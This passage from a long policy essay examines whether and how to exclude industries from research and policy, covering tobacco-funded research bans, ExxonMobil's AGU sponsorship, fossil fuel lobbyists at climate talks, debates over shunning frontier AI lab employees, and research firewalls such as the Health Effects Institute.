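Ten years later the *BMJ* reversed its position and, together with *Heart*, *Thorax* and *BMJ Open*, announced that it would no longer consider any study funded even partly by the tobacco industry. Godlee, Malone and Timmis (2013) wrote in the joint editorial that the journals would not serve an industry perpetuating "the most deadly disease epidemic of our times". The editors accused cigarette makers of deliberately using research to produce ignorance, as The Independent reported in *UK medical journals will no longer consider research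 funded by tobacco industry*. They also argued, in a passage reproduced by Microwave News, that bias and misconduct are often impossible to detect. If so, journals can't rely on peer review to catch them.

That last argument would also rule out drug companies, whose trials the *BMJ* still publishes despite the bias that Cochrane measured. Drug companies differ in that their products may help patients, and often nobody else will pay for the trials. Sponsorship bias was therefore not enough to justify the ban, and the editors had to rely on the tobacco industry's record and products.

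Most leading journals have not followed. In 2024 BMJ Group reported on an investigation of 40 of them, which found that only eight barred tobacco-funded studies. Six of the ten respiratory medicine journals did so, but only one of the ten cancer journals and none of the ten heart journals did, although smoking is a major cause of heart disease. At the same time, the *BMJ* journals extended their own ban to authors with personal financial ties to the tobacco industry.

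A ban on industry funding can expand to exclude industry employees. In 2021 Philip Morris International bought Vectura, a British company that makes inhalers for lung disease, for about £1 billion. Respiratory societies had long barred researchers whom tobacco companies funded directly. In January 2022 they extended the ban to employees of firms that tobacco companies had acquired, according to Nature's *Tobacco publishing ban for researchers at industry-owned firms* (2022). Medical Brief reported that those employees could no longer publish in the societies' journals or speak at their meetings. Vectura scientists who stayed in their jobs therefore lost access to the main audience for their work.

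The ban probably did hurt Philip Morris. In 2024 it agreed to sell Vectura for an initial £150 million, and its chief executive complained about the criticism and outside constraints that had come with owning it. This is one of the few cases in which exclusion plausibly cost a tobacco company a lot of money, though Vectura may also have been a bad purchase. The scientists had no say in the purchase or the sale.

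### How one research society closed its doors

The Society for Research on Nicotine and Tobacco (SRNT) excluded the tobacco industry in steps over 14 years (SRNT, 2025). It barred tobacco company employees from membership in 2010, from reviewing papers and conference abstracts by 2017, and from attending its annual meeting in 2021. In 2024 it barred industry-funded research from both the meeting and its journal, *Nicotine & Tobacco Research*.

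The 2021 decision followed complaints about conduct. City AM's *Tobacco staff banned from global smoking research conference for ‘unprofessional’ behaviour* reports that members accused industry staff of disrespecting speakers during questions, attending members-only sessions, and using the society's name in press releases to imply it endorsed their findings. Industry employees made up 10% of attendees in 2019. The society's president, Megan Piper, acknowledged in SRNT's *2021 Annual Report* (2021) that the ban went against the society's founding commitment to the open exchange of peer-reviewed science, but the board went ahead because it also had to protect public trust.

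Some of these complaints had narrower remedies. The society could have expelled rude questioners, and it did send letters demanding that an e-cigarette maker stop implying the society had validated the company's research. But a code of conduct would not have stopped companies from using their presence at the meeting to look respectable.

The board based the 2024 ban instead on a recommendation from the society's racial equity task force, which cited the industry's long history of targeting racial minorities. By then the journal was publishing no more than two or three industry-funded papers a year out of more than 120, and the annual meeting had fewer than 10 such posters among more than 1,200 submissions. The field therefore lost little knowledge, but the ban can't have removed much bias either.

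Members still disagree about what counts as the tobacco industry. SRNT's definition includes public relations firms, law firms and foundations that have taken tobacco companies' money, but excludes manufacturers of leaf-free nicotine products unless a tobacco company fully or partly owns them. An employee of an independent vaping company can attend the annual meeting, but an employee of a vaping company partly owned by a cigarette maker can't, even if both companies sell the same device.

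In SRNT's *Facilitated Board Discussion Report* (2025), Shyanika Rose, Andy Tan and Micah Berman argue for closing this gap by barring all makers of non-medicinal nicotine and anyone who has consulted for them in the previous five years. They don't regard this as censorship, because companies can publish elsewhere and members can read the results. SRNT-Oceania (2025), the society's regional chapter, already has a stricter rule that covers consultants and indirect funding.

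### Routes around the bans

Philip Morris announced in 2017 that it would give a new body, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, up to $80 million a year. Its first president, Derek Yach, had helped to create the tobacco treaty while working at WHO. Legg, Legendre and Gilmore (2021) examined how the foundation got research published and compared the foundation with the industry bodies that litigation had forced to close. Philip Morris later stopped funding the foundation, which changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking. SRNT's definition counts past funding, so it still covers the organization.

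In 2021 Juul Labs, then the best-known American e-cigarette maker, paid $51,000 for an entire issue of the *American Journal of Health Behavior*, which carried 11 studies that the company had funded. Three members of the editorial board resigned. Disclosure worked as intended, since Juul's funding was public, but it did not prevent a single company from paying for the contents of an academic journal issue.

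Industry scientists also have their own meetings. In September 2021, shortly after SRNT closed its annual meeting to them, nine presented at a summit run by the International Association on Smoking Control and Harm Reduction. A year later, 24 did, according to Tobacco Tactics' *The International Association on Smoking Control and Harm Reduction (SCOHRE)*. Companies can also post studies on their own websites or on preprint servers, where funding statements may not be checked, a researcher explained on the University of Bath's podcast *Deadly Industry*. In politics, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, tobacco companies increasingly use front groups and approach ministries other than health, where officials know less about Article 5.3.

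These detours make industry research less prestigious, which is partly the bans' purpose. They may also make the research harder to criticise. An industry toxicologist presenting at SRNT's meeting would have faced questions from people who had spent their careers fighting tobacco companies, but she probably won't at a summit for supporters of her employer's products. Nobody has measured whether industry papers got better or worse after the bans.

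### The case for keeping industry in

In 2021, *Nicotine & Tobacco Research* published an industry study of how heated tobacco products, which warm tobacco without burning it, affect markers of potential harm in the body. The journal's editor, Marcus Munafò, wrote in an editorial that such papers were rare but that "for some even one article is too many". The journal broadly followed its society's policies, which still allowed industry-funded research. Cross (2021), in *NTR Clarifies Tobacco Industry Policy*, welcomed the editorial on a website for vapers and added the principle that readers should debate evidence on its scientific merits and not on who produced it.

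Tobacco companies make the same case. When the *BMJ* announced its ban, British American Tobacco replied that it had spent heavily on laboratories to study less harmful products and wanted other scientists to review the findings, according to Tobacco Reporter's *BAT ‘disappointed’ at BMJ U-turn on tobacco-industry funded research*. Given the industry's history, readers could reasonably ignore the argument if nobody else agreed with it.

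But some of the industry's opponents do agree. In 2024 Michael Cummings, who has testified against cigarette companies in court, and several colleagues published a commentary calling for open science and disclosure of data at SRNT. Most of the society's leaders interviewed for a review it published (SRNT, 2024) also wanted it to stay open to all research, with stringent peer review and extreme transparency about the tobacco industry. But they wanted tighter control over how the industry's employees and consultants took part.

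Their argument is strongest where companies hold knowledge that outsiders lack. An American company that wants to sell a new tobacco product must submit its studies to the FDA. The agency then bases decisions that affect millions of smokers on research that independent scientists may never get to question in person. Letting companies present the research, on condition that they deposit the raw data, would expose more of it to criticism than a ban would.

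The National Cancer Institute once relied on a similar argument. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, it invited tobacco companies to help plan its search for a less hazardous cigarette because it believed they had product expertise it lacked and wanted to sell something safer. The companies did have the expertise, but the institute had to take their motives largely on trust, and the search did not produce a safe cigarette.

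Vaping is the best test of these arguments, because the conflict of interest is less complete. A smoker who switches entirely to e-cigarettes probably lowers his risk, and the company can still make money from him. But most large tobacco companies still sell cigarettes, and a company that profits from nicotine gains when teenagers start vaping.

Researchers have not needed the industry's help to answer the main question about e-cigarettes, which is whether they help smokers quit. In 2019 Peter Hajek and colleagues reported a British trial with 886 smokers, paid for by public and charitable funds. After a year, 18.0% of those given e-cigarettes had stopped smoking, compared with 9.9% of those given nicotine replacement such as patches or gum. A journal that refused every tobacco-funded paper on vaping could still have published that result.

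Heated tobacco is different, because tobacco companies funded all 11 of the randomised trials found by Cochrane's 2022 review. A strict ban would leave doctors with no trials to read. Publishing the trials is also risky, since *Hidden flaws in e-cigarette industry-funded studies* warns that industry-funded studies of nicotine products can look sound at first glance and still have serious flaws. Paying for independent trials would be better, but until someone does, editors have to choose between publishing biased evidence and publishing none.

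Exclusion can also become a test of opinion. The interference index credits 46 countries with resisting the industry's "narrative on harm reduction" because they banned e-cigarettes and heated tobacco. A government that allowed e-cigarettes after reading Hajek's trial would get no credit, even if its officials had never met a tobacco lobbyist. The index therefore partly measures whether a country disagrees with the industry rather than whether it is independent of it.

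Individuals feel this pressure. Filter's *Next Time It Could Be You* describes a charity organiser who received an ominous warning before moderating a panel at an industry-linked nicotine forum. Filter supports vaping, and its publisher has taken money from tobacco companies, so it has an interest in such stories. But SRNT's own trainees described similar pressure. They asked for an anonymous session without board members or staff because they feared that saying the wrong thing would hurt their careers. Some worried that they would lose grants if they landed on the "wrong side" of a dispute, and they didn't know whom to trust for advice about jobs outside universities. The session covered several controversies, and the arguments over industry were older than the 2024 ban, so the ban can't be the only cause of these fears, but it clearly had not ended the hostility.

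### ExxonMobil and the geophysicists

In 2015 the American Geophysical Union (AGU), a large association of earth and space scientists, adopted a policy against taking money from organisations that promote scientific misinformation or fund others that do. The same year, ExxonMobil gave the AGU $35,000 to sponsor a students' breakfast at its autumn meeting.

In February 2016 more than 100 geoscientists published an open letter asking the American Geophysical Union (AGU) to refuse ExxonMobil's sponsorship. They argued that the company had misled the public about climate change for decades, even though its own scientists had projected the warming, and that it still funded groups that spread misinformation, such as the American Legislative Exchange Council. They did not ask the AGU to stop ExxonMobil's scientists from attending or presenting at its meetings.

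The board announced in April that it would keep the sponsor. It had concluded that it could not determine unequivocally whether the company was currently taking part in misinformation, directly or indirectly, and that the breakfast did not threaten the AGU's reputation.

The board required certainty about current conduct, a standard that will almost never be met, because companies rarely admit that they are paying for misinformation and the internal documents that prove it tend to appear decades later. A workable policy would set a lower standard of proof and state how long past deception counts. The board also had little to lose by refusing the sponsorship. More than 20,000 people attended the meeting, so the money came to less than $2 per person, and ExxonMobil's scientists could still have shared what they knew.

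### Fossil fuel delegates at the climate talks

The UN's climate negotiations have no rule like Article 5.3. Companies can attend the annual conferences through trade associations and other observer groups, or as guests of a government. Campaigners want the UN to adopt a conflict-of-interest policy, and they have publicised the problem by counting the industry representatives who attend.

The campaigners, a coalition called Kick Big Polluters Out and its allies, go through the UN's list of participants to count fossil fuel lobbyists. They include anyone who represents a fossil fuel company or its trade group, and anyone they can reasonably assume is there to influence policy in the industry's favour.

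| Conference | Fossil fuel lobbyists counted |
|---|---|
| Glasgow, 2021 | 503 |
| Sharm el-Sheikh, 2022 | 636 |
| Dubai, 2023 | 2,456 |
| Baku, 2024 | 1,773 |
| Belém, 2025 | About 1,600 |

The Belém figure was about one participant in 25, according to Enternasyonal Dayanışma's *COP31 fosil yakıt şirketleriyle dolu!* (2026). The increase in Dubai is partly due to the conference's very large size and a UN rule that, from 2023, required people to state their affiliation and their relationship to whoever had nominated them. The rule let campaigners identify lobbyists they would previously have missed. The count also treats an engineer who speaks at a side event the same as an executive who sits with a country's negotiators.

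For the Antalya conference in November 2026, the coalition changed its method. Kick Big Polluters Out's *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026) counts 103 groups with records of obstructing climate policy. Of these, 60 are from the fossil fuel industry, and the rest include banks, food companies and technology firms. It lists 222 of their delegates on "overflow" badges, which governments give to guests outside their official teams, and 203 who came through non-governmental organisations. Another 45 were guests of Türkiye, the host, and 31 sat on countries' official delegations. If these categories don't overlap, the total is 501 people, or about 0.5% of the more than 92,000 who registered. This total can't be compared with the 1,600 in Belém to show progress, because the new count excludes fossil fuel companies whose lobbying records aren't bad enough.

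Other counts in Antalya were mixed. *EU brings fewer fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31 following public pressure* (Sabido, 2026) reports that European Union governments brought fewer of these lobbyists than before, after public pressure. But Italy's delegation included 50 fossil fuel representatives, up from 12 the year before, according to *Polluting Industries Swarm COP31, Outnumber Climate-Vulnerable Nations* (Anderson, 2026). Transparency International found that 43 of the 218 business participants in Australia's delegation had links to fossil fuels.

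The disclosure rule has a large gap. A Transparency International analysis described in *COP31* (Gulati, 2026) found that 19% of national delegates chose not to disclose their relationship to the body that nominated them. The figure is 42% if it includes those who described themselves only as a "guest". In 2025 the UN also asked participants from outside government to say who was paying for their trip, but it exempted people on government badges. A similar exemption would cover about half of the 501 delegates in Antalya.

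It is unclear how much these delegates change the outcome. The Dubai conference had the most lobbyists on record, and the head of Abu Dhabi's national oil company presided over it. Yet it produced the first agreement at these talks to call for a transition away from fossil fuels. The Belém conference had fewer lobbyists, and its main decision did not mention fossil fuels. Lobbyists may have weakened both texts, but the number who attend is a poor guide to their influence.

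Excluding industry would also do less in climate negotiations than it did in tobacco control. Saudi Arabia's government depends on oil revenue and has a seat by right in a process that works by consensus. Even if it sent only civil servants and no Aramco staff, its negotiators would probably take the same position. The case for a ban is stronger for countries such as France and Italy, which say they want ambitious climate policy but still give badges to companies that oppose it.

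### When exclusion was defensible

Tobacco control had three advantages that the other cases only partly shared. The companies' deception was well documented, both in millions of pages of internal records and in a 2006 US federal court ruling that they had defrauded the public. Their main business could not prosper if the policy succeeded. Independent researchers could also establish the harms of smoking without the companies' help, by following smokers and non-smokers for years and comparing their death rates.

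Oil companies have been nearly as deceptive as tobacco companies, and their interests conflict with climate policy for as long as they depend on oil and gas. But governments need their engineers' knowledge of pipelines, methane leaks and carbon storage, and university research can't replace all of it. Drug companies have also deceived regulators, sometimes badly, but medicine shares their goal of finding drugs that work and relies on their trials. The case for exclusion can differ even within one industry. The deception is the same for heated tobacco as it was for cigarettes, but heated tobacco lacks the independent evidence that existed for cigarettes.

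A field that meets these conditions still has to decide what to ban.

| Target of the ban | What it stops | What the company can still do | Knowledge at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Helping to draft rules, partnerships with government | Lobby through front groups and friendly ministries | Little, if the law compels the company to report |
| Its money | Sponsorship and funded papers that borrow an institution's good name | Publish elsewhere or set up a foundation | Studies that nobody else will pay for |
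| Its employees | Lobbying in corridors, recruiting junior researchers | Send consultants or hold its own meetings | Practical expertise, and doubts that staff would share only in person |

Refusing a company's sponsorship needs the least justification, because an academic society loses only money. Barring a company from helping to draft its own regulation is also easy to defend if officials can still question the company in public. Refusing its research is harder to defend, and the decision should depend on whether anyone else is studying the same thing.

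Barring employees requires the most evidence, because an employee may have had no part in the company's deception and may even be trying to expose it. Proposals to exclude AI lab staff have to meet this standard. Institutions that bar employees should at least let them return after they leave the company, as Rose, Tan and Berman's five-year limit for consultants would. Employees who expect to stay barred after leaving have one less reason to quit.

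## The case for and against shunning lab employees

Some AI safety critics would treat a job at a frontier lab as shameful, and a few would refuse to be friends with anyone who has one. This would be similar to a journal's ban on tobacco scientists, but without an institution, a written rule, or an editor who can defend it.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US is one of those few. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), she writes that in 2016 she favoured putting safety-minded people into OpenAI, while it was still small enough for them to shape. She thinks this stopped working around the launch of ChatGPT, when the companies had a valuable product and a race to win. In her view, one new employee among a thousand would not change the company and would probably be influenced by working there.

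Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, goes further in *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working* in the AI industry. He wants critics to call lab staff evil and ostracise them, then offer them redemption if they blow the whistle and join the campaign. He argues that the public directs moral judgements at people, so it won't believe the labs endanger everyone's children if critics still treat lab staff as part of their own tribe.

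The usual argument for shunning has four premises:

1. The labs' work is gravely dangerous.
2. Their employees contribute to the danger.
3. Social acceptance helps the labs to recruit and keep those employees.
4. Withdrawing acceptance would slow or improve the labs at a tolerable cost.

People on both sides often use "shunning" loosely, for acts that need very different amounts of justification.

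| Act | What has to be true to justify it | What the critic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Criticising a company | Its conduct is dangerous | Some of the company's cooperation |
| Criticising someone's career choice | That person's job adds to the danger | Misjudging someone whose job reduces it |
| Declining to collaborate | Joint work would help the lab more than it helps safety | Access to models, data and expertise |
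| Refusing social contact | The friendship helps the lab or biases the critic, and ending it does more good than keeping it | Information, influence and a possible ally |

### What employees contribute to the danger

Many lab employees accept the first premise. One employee who replied to Miller works on making Anthropic's models more capable, and put the chance that this was a horrible mistake at around 25%. The employee took the job anyway, believing that on balance it made human extinction less likely. The disagreement with such employees is over how a particular job affects the risk.

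Lab jobs differ a lot in how they affect the danger from AI. A security engineer who stops thieves from copying a model probably makes the world safer even if her employer is reckless, because the thieves might be even more reckless. An engineer who trains larger models brings the danger closer, if the critics are right. Safety research is harder to classify. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is widely regarded as a safety technique, but it also helped turn language models into products.

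Remmelt Ellen argued in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that safety teams at the labs also help companies recruit idealists, lobby politicians and reassure customers. He added that managers can move safety staff to commercial work. In a separate discussion about OpenAI, a commenter said that people hired for alignment research there had basically not ended up on other work against their will. Another answered that an employer can move the boundary a little at a time, and asked how often a junior engineer could refuse before losing the job.

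The second premise therefore holds for many jobs but not all, so a critic has to ask people what they do before judging them. Eevee (2023) objected even to that in *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*. EAs, or effective altruists, belong to a movement that encourages people to choose careers by how much good they do, and many AI safety researchers came from it. Eevee asked EAs not to scrutinise each other's jobs uninvited, because outsiders rarely know someone's reasons and nobody knows which approach to safety will work. After complaints, Eevee clarified that the request was meant to protect people doing safety work at the labs, not those making AI more capable.

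Commenters on the post objected that the same reasons would protect someone who advertised cigarettes. One argued that polite criticism is how people find out whether someone is acting in good faith, since a person who has thought about an objection will usually have an answer. Another described meeting a developer at a party who worked on capabilities at Anthropic, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and did not seem to have thought much about safety.

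These are good arguments for criticising career choices, but they count against refusing social contact, because a critic who won't go to a party with a developer doesn't hear the developer's answer or press them to give one.

### The dispute over job boards

The third premise is easiest to examine where outsiders help the labs recruit. 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit, runs a job board that many people interested in AI safety use. In early 2024 it was listing lab jobs well outside safety, and Ellen complained about postings for prompt engineers and IT support. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied that lab work could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles". The organisation generally advised that the choice depends on the role, the company and the person.

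That summer, *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* called on 80,000 Hours to stop listing OpenAI jobs altogether. OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people, but according to the post it had delivered far less. It had also used exit agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it. The post accepted that someone with a clear plan and a strong will might still do good at OpenAI, but argued that a job board also attracts people who know little about the company and are less likely to resist its influence. The post called for some way for OpenAI to regain good standing, though it struggled to name a convincing gesture that the company was likely to make.

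The manager of the 80,000 Hours job board answered that a listing was not an endorsement. The organization had lost confidence in OpenAI and had limited its listings there to security and direct safety work, which he still thought valuable. Each lab listing also linked to an article on the pros and cons of working at an AI company.

Critics replied that readers would take a listing as an endorsement whatever 80,000 Hours intended. One critic, who organises local safety groups, considered boycotting 80,000 Hours until it added warnings. Another asked whether 80,000 Hours would advertise a job as an environmental manager at BP. Such a manager would clean up spills, but would also improve BP's image and help it avoid regulation. Someone else replied that advertising the BP job didn't seem obviously absurd, so the analogy did little to settle the disagreement.

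Dropping a lab's jobs from a board is easier to defend than shunning its staff. The company loses free advertising, but no friendships end, and anyone determined to apply can still use the company's website. Because they can, dropping the jobs probably doesn't reduce hiring by much. A prominent warning on each listing would address the worry about uninformed applicants with even fewer drawbacks, and would keep the security jobs visible. The decision matters more now than it did in 2024 because AI jobs will fill more of the board. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that the board would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change.

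### What the labs and the critics would lose

Shunning might not slow the labs, because they can hire someone else. A commenter on Ellen's post argued that if safety-minded people turn down lab jobs, slightly less skilled and much less worried people will take them. When a forum member called Jason put a similar point to Elmore, she predicted that almost nothing would change at the labs if the effective altruists left, because they weren't influencing the companies. Another commenter found it surprising that labs would pay such high salaries to people who weren't helping. A third suggested that these employees could be helping to build lucrative AI without making it safer.

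Elmore's prediction undercuts the fourth premise. If a mass departure would change almost nothing at the labs, shunning can't slow them by causing one. She bases her case instead on how lab jobs affect critics. She argues that people keep quiet about the danger because they have signed confidentiality agreements, hope to work at a lab, or defer to friends who work at one. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that this gives some people, but not everyone, a reason to keep their distance from the labs. His argument is more convincing. Someone who audits a lab has good reason to avoid close friendships there even if they don't believe its employees are doing wrong, just as a doctor has good reason to skip a drug company's dinners.

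Shunning would also affect some labs more than others. In an essay written before ChatGPT's release, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten compared AI safety to an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which people from Exxon and Greenpeace went to the same parties. He understood why outsiders found this strange, but he thought a campaign of shame would do the most harm to the companies whose people took safety seriously, which he identified as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies that cared less, such as Facebook, would then take the lead. Critics might also lose the labs' funding for safety research, early access to models, and the goodwill of AI researchers who had not yet taken a side.

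How much this matters depends on how far ahead the leading labs are. In 2026 a commenter on *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* estimated that Meta and xAI were two to five months behind the leaders. If that is right, a year-long pause at only the three leading labs would let others overtake them.

The employees most likely to care about a critic's disapproval are also the most likely to agree with the critic. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quoted a count of the lab staff who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* on the day it came out: 546 from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or about 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of each company's staff listed on LinkedIn.

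Suppose shunning drove out half of Anthropic's signatories and the company replaced them with people who would not have signed. Anthropic would stay the same size, but the share of signatories would fall from 9.8% to 4.9%. The critics would have fewer allies inside the company, and they would have slowed it only if the replacements were worse at their jobs.

Critics who shun lab employees would probably also learn less. Tobacco researchers could exclude the industry and still show that smoking kills, but AI critics depend on employees for much of what they know. Elmore makes an exception for people who want to "spill dirt", but an employee is more likely to confide in a friend than in someone who has publicly rejected her. Jason suggested that lab staff could protect their own judgement by keeping enough friends outside the company that they would feel able to leave it, so critics who end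 those friendships make leaving harder.

Miller answers that critics have already tried friendship. For a decade, he wrote, safety experts have talked to AI developers and well-meaning people have taken jobs at the labs to nudge them, and "none of that has worked". The experience of Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, supports him. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes Turner's 2026 campaign inside the company against a military contract he considered unethical. Google signed the contract, and he left. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes him saying he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

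These cases are good evidence that worried employees, even senior ones, often can't stop a decision the company wants to make. They are weaker evidence that the labs would be no worse without such people, because nobody can observe the same company without them. Persuasion may have failed for reasons that would also make shunning fail, such as competition and money.

Employees have more power when many of them act together. After OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. A commenter on *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an appeal to quit, argued that concerned staff should stay so that many of them could one day demand a pause together. But OpenAI's staff used their power to overrule a board that had tried to restrain the company's leader, which is a reason for caution about this plan.

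Supporters of faster AI development also discuss ostracism. *E/acc Cancel Culture?*, published by From the New World and written from that side, names Anthropic and the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks as effective targets for boycotts or ostracism. It calls Anthropic's employees a grey zone because they disagree among themselves. A safety researcher at Anthropic could be unwelcome both among lab critics and among people who want faster development.

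### Publishing the conditions for resignation

A critic who doesn't want to shun lab employees can still ask what would make them leave. In his reply to Elmore, Jason suggested that employees publish "yellow lines", at which they would seriously consider leaving, and "red lines", at which they would commit to it. William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, had given a reason to do something similar in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He wrote that if he had joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler, he would have wanted to stop once Hitler was no longer likely to build a bomb. Someone who joins a lab for a particular reason should likewise notice when that reason no longer holds.

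At a house party in 2026, a blogger who writes as Lovkush suggested to a capabilities researcher from Anthropic that lab employees should publicly state their red lines. A friend had just told the researcher that people at frontier labs were committing an evil act. The researcher objected that public red lines would become a "checkbox exercise", with everyone copying the same empty statement. Lovkush proposed that employees instead post every six months that they had reflected on the risks and benefits and decided to stay or leave. He thought people would be reluctant to post this if it wasn't true. The proposal then shrank to a private conversation every six months. The researcher seemed to accept that this would be useful, but they parted without exchanging contact details. Lovkush still thinks that employees who fear a catastrophe, or who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, owe the public a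 regular statement of their red lines.

Earlier pledges give some support to the researcher's objection. In 2018 DeepMind, its co-founder Demis Hassabis and Google's Jeff Dean pledged not to participate in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner argues that after the Pentagon contract the signatories could honestly explain themselves, renounce the pledge or quit, but had done none of these. However, the pledge did not commit anyone to resign.

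A better statement would name an event that outsiders can check, a deadline and an action. "I will leave if the company stops taking safety seriously" commits the employee to very little, because the company will always say that it takes safety seriously. "I will resign within 60 days if the company releases a model that it should withhold under its own safety policy" is much harder to reinterpret later. But a precise commitment also shows managers how far they can go before they lose someone, and they may keep that person out of meetings where a breach would come to light. Publishing one is also riskier for an employee with unvested shares or a work visa.

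*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* addresses a different problem, that one resignation rarely slows a lab. It proposes a pledge committing employees to stop capabilities work for a set number of months. The pledge would take effect only once enough people had signed at every major lab, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. Until then, a website would show only anonymised totals. Because the labs would stop together, the pledge would avoid handing the lead to the least careful company. But the organisers would have to verify that signatories work at a lab without alerting their employers, and foreign staff in the United States on H-1B visas who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. The pledge is still only a proposal, and its author is looking for someone else to run it.

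### The evidence on stigma

Miller's main evidence is historical. Campaigners made slavery, landmines and chemical weapons disgraceful, and he argues that laws against such things work badly without stigma, because police and soldiers have to believe in a ban before they will enforce it. But stigma, laws and treaties tended to develop together, so we can't tell from this history how much stigma achieved alone. In most of these examples, campaigners also stigmatized a practice or a weapon rather than the people involved. One commenter looked for a campaign against the researchers behind a harmful technology and could think only of campaigns against companies, executives and politicians.

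Opponents of Miller's plea pointed to militant vegans, who call meat-eaters murderers and convert few of them. Another commenter noted that the comparison is unfair in one respect, because most people eat meat but very few build frontier AI. A campaign against AI researchers would therefore insult fewer people and provoke less public resentment, though it would still have to persuade the researchers themselves.

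The evidence on how lab employees react to condemnation is so far anecdotal. An alignment researcher at OpenAI told Miller's supporters that the thread, which by then included a comparison with Adolf Eichmann, did not make him want to engage with them. The Anthropic researcher at the party took the accusation well and kept talking, perhaps because Lovkush's friend had condemned the work but said that the people doing it weren't evil.

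There is slightly better evidence that a lab suffers when its own staff turn against it. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late and that some company sources partly blamed low morale. The company had faced strong opposition from its employees. But several top researchers had left for competing labs, so Google's loss may not have slowed the industry. Nothing suggests, either, that outsiders caused the discontent by refusing to socialise with employees.

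Nobody has measured whether disapproval from friends or critics changes who joins a lab, who leaves, or what the company does. The labs could help by publishing their job-offer acceptance rates by role, since an effective stigma should lower acceptance in capabilities jobs first. Without their help, researchers could survey people who turned down or left lab jobs, asking for their reasons before mentioning social pressure. The survey should also include people who stayed, and ask whether losing friends among the critics made them more likely to leave or just gave them fewer people to talk to outside the company.

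## Taking industry money and access while staying independent

A group that checks frontier labs needs salaries for its researchers and models to test, and the labs can provide both. If the group refuses everything they offer, it can study only public models, which may be months behind the ones a company uses internally. If it accepts, readers may wonder whether it would publish a finding that embarrassed a lab that supports it. Air pollution and alcohol researchers have both tried to solve this with firewalls, with very different results.

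### What a firewall has to separate

A sponsor can influence research through at least five powers, and a firewall that blocks one of them may leave the others open.

| Power | What a sponsor can do with it | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Paying | Give agreeable researchers more work | Funders with opposing interests, or a pool that someone else distributes |
| Choosing the question | Pay only for studies likely to help it | An independent committee picks the topics and the teams |
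| Seeing the data | Prepare a rebuttal early, or tune a product to pass the test | The sponsor waits until publication, while independent checkers get access |
| Controlling publication | Bury or soften bad results | A right to publish, agreed before the work starts |
| Ending the arrangement | Threaten to leave | Long fixed terms and public notice of any withdrawal |

The tobacco companies' Center for Indoor Air Research had only a partial firewall, because executives still chose many of its projects on second-hand smoke.

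### The Health Effects Institute

In the late 1970s, American car makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other's evidence on the harm from exhaust fumes. In 1980 they set up a non-profit, the Health Effects Institute (HEI), and agreed to split its core costs equally. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor fired on Richard Nixon's orders.

HEI's sponsors can suggest topics, but an independent board runs the institute. A Research Committee of outside scientists chooses and supervises the projects. A separate Review Committee, which has no part in choosing projects, assesses each final report. HEI publishes the report together with the Review Committee's commentary, regardless of which sponsor the results favor.

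The equal split probably matters as much as the committees, because if either sponsor tried to tilt a study, the other would have a reason to object. Similarly, members of the FDA's drug committees with ties to several competing companies voted much like members with no ties.

An early test of HEI's independence was a carbon monoxide study that it funded partly with car makers' money. At several medical centres, 63 men with heart disease exercised after breathing either clean air or low levels of the gas. In 1989 the researchers reported that the gas brought on chest pain sooner, which supported the kind of limit that car makers had to meet.

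In its best-known project, HEI checked other researchers' work. Researchers at Harvard had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993, after adjusting for smoking and other factors, they reported that the death rate was 26% higher in Steubenville, Ohio, the most polluted city, than in Portage, Wisconsin, the least polluted. A larger study of American Cancer Society volunteers also found higher death rates in more polluted areas. The EPA drew on both studies in 1997 when it set its first limits on fine particles.

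Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it asked HEI to arrange an independent reanalysis instead. HEI gave the job to a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team compared a sample of the computer records with the original questionnaires and death certificates, then repeated the published calculations. It found few errors, and correcting them raised the excess from 26% to 28%.

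Krewski's team then tested whether the result held under other statistical models and with variables that the original researchers had not used. The main association held, but the risk was higher among people with less education, and in the Cancer Society data, sulphur dioxide seemed to account for part of the effect attributed to particles. HEI published all of these findings in 2000.

The dispute continued after the reanalysis because the public still couldn't see the data. In 2013 a House of Representatives committee subpoenaed the EPA for the data. In January 2021 the EPA issued a rule that gave less weight to studies whose data were unavailable for checking, but a court struck it down within weeks. Many of the people who complained about the lack of access wanted weaker regulation, but they were right that HEI had asked them to trust the reanalysis even though they hadn't chosen the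 team and couldn't see the records.

Delay is another drawback. The reanalysis took about three years. In 1999 an HEI panel judged existing studies of diesel exhaust and lung cancer too weak to show how large the risk was, and it was 2015 before another HEI panel found newer studies good enough. Both judgements may have been correct, but a company facing regulation gains from each year of uncertainty, so it can benefit from paying for careful research without influencing any of it.

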